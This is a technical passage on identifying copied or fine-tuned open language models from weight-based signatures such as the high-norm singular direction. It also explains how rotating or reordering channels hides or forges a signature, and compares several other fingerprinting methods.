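Copying an open model and training it further is far cheaper than starting from nothing, and its developers may want to know when someone has done so. Wang and colleagues propose the high-norm direction as a signature. To avoid running the model or locating its step-up layer, they compute the leading left singular vector $u_\ell$ of every layer $\ell$ from the weights, and define the distance between models $M$ and $M'$ as the smallest angle between corresponding layers:

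$$d(M,M')=\min_\ell\,\arccos\,\lvert u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell\rvert .$$

Fine-tuning barely changes LLaMA2-7B's direction, whereas LLaMA3-8B's direction is nearly perpendicular to LLaMA2-7B's. The fine-tuned versions included three CodeLlama models, which are made for programming. These are a demanding case because Meta trained the basic version on another 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used in LLaMA2's original training.

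In a wider comparison, Vicuna 1.5 grouped with LLaMA2 rather than with Vicuna 1.1 and 1.3, and LLaMA3.1 grouped with LLaMA3. MPT-7B and its variants formed a separate group. These groupings match what the developers have published about the models.

Such a signature can work because training runs with the same architecture and data can produce different directions. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest channels of the high-norm token were different in every run. In the run they followed closely, these channels were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. However, two runs of their own 51-million-parameter model shared one of their three largest channels, so the separation isn't perfect.

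The comparison by Wang and colleagues covers about four separate pre-training runs: the original LLaMA (the basis of the older Vicunas), LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and MPT. These form six pairs of unrelated ancestors. Six correct results out of six are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 39 percent. The true rate is probably far lower. Even if each layer's direction lay along a single random channel out of 4,096, two unrelated 32-layer models would match in at least one layer only about 0.8 percent of the time.

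### Changes that hide or forge the signature

The angle can be computed only between models whose hidden states have the same length, which excludes many pruned models. Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, for instance, descends from LLaMA2-7B but has 2,560 channels instead of 4,096. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) still matched all 32 of its layers to the original by comparing units inside the feed-forward blocks. *FNF* (2026) also addresses models of different sizes and architectures.

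A more serious weakness affects models of equal size. Anyone who has the weights can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the model computes. If $Q$ is a rotation and $w$ the scale factors of the RMSNorm before a feed-forward block, the changes there are

$$h'=Qh,\qquad W'_{\text{gate}}=W_{\text{gate}}\,\mathrm{diag}(w)\,Q^{\mathsf T},\qquad W'_{\text{down}}=QW_{\text{down}},\qquad u'=Qu,$$

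with new scale factors of 1. The up matrix changes like the gate matrix, and the attention matrices and vocabulary tables change to match. A rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number, and $Q^{\mathsf T}$ undoes $Q$ before the gate matrix acts. The output is identical apart from rounding errors, but the signature has moved from $u$ to $Qu$.

The simplest case is reordering the channels. In LLaMA2-7B, moving the two massive channels to other positions turns the direction by nearly 90 degrees, so the copy would look unrelated even with no further training. Quantization tools also use rotations, so a developer who stores a rotated model could erase the signature by accident.

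The same freedom lets a dishonest developer forge a match. Because a rotation can take any direction to any other, the developer could rotate an unrelated model until its signature matched a competitor's, then accuse the competitor of copying. A small angle between signatures is therefore good evidence of shared ancestry only if nobody had a reason to manipulate either model.

Shuffling the units inside a feed-forward block should not change the shared direction, because the block's output is a sum over units and doesn't depend on their order. Shuffling does make a direct comparison of weights unreliable. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that it removed more than 93 percent of the similarity between fine-tuned models and their originals in four 7B-scale families.

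### Comparison with other fingerprints

No independent test of this signature seems to exist. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six other methods on seven model families, counting two models as related if their similarity is at least 0.5. PCS, one of the six, compares weights directly, ICS compares products of weight matrices, and *REEF* (2024) compares the hidden states that two models produce for the same texts. TrFP, which Tang and colleagues propose, uses only lengths: how much each layer changes the last token's hidden state, how this varies between layers, and how far the state has moved in total.

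| Method | Related pairs recognized | Unrelated pairs rejected | Similarity of CodeLlama-7B to LLaMA2-7B | Similarity after reordering hidden channels (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 91.7% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| *REEF* | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*REEF* scored 0 percent partly because all the methods shared one threshold. Its average similarity was 0.89 for related pairs and 0.73 for unrelated pairs, so a higher threshold would reject many unrelated pairs, though the two groups overlap. The CodeLlama column is more relevant to the high-norm direction, which stayed stable in a case where ICS found almost no similarity.

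*REEF* reports that ICS also falls to nearly zero when the channels are reordered, but Tang and colleagues find that it doesn't change. The products in ICS cancel a reordering only if every matrix uses the same new order, so the two tests may have reordered the weights differently.

ICS fails after a rotation with new scale factors. When Zhu and colleagues rotated LLaMA2-7B this way, the three ICS products had similarities of 0.08 to 0.10 with those of the original, about the same as for unrelated models. Their own test still identified the copy. It first matches the units inside the feed-forward blocks by their activations, which a rotation of the residual stream doesn't change.

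Singular values also avoid the problem, because a rotation changes a matrix's singular vectors but not its singular values. *SELF (2025)* builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, and reordering the hidden channels barely changed it.

The high-norm direction could also be made independent of the coordinates. If $E$ is the embedding table, with one row per vocabulary token, a rotation turns it into $EQ^{\mathsf T}$, and

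$$E'u'=EQ^{\mathsf T}Qu=Eu .$$

The list $Eu$ has one number for each vocabulary token and is unchanged by both reordering and rotation. It would also allow comparisons between models with different hidden sizes, provided they use the same vocabulary. It is untested whether $Eu$ stays as stable under fine-tuning as $u$ does and differs as clearly between unrelated models. Checking it on LLaMA2-7B, CodeLlama and a rotated copy would require only their weights.
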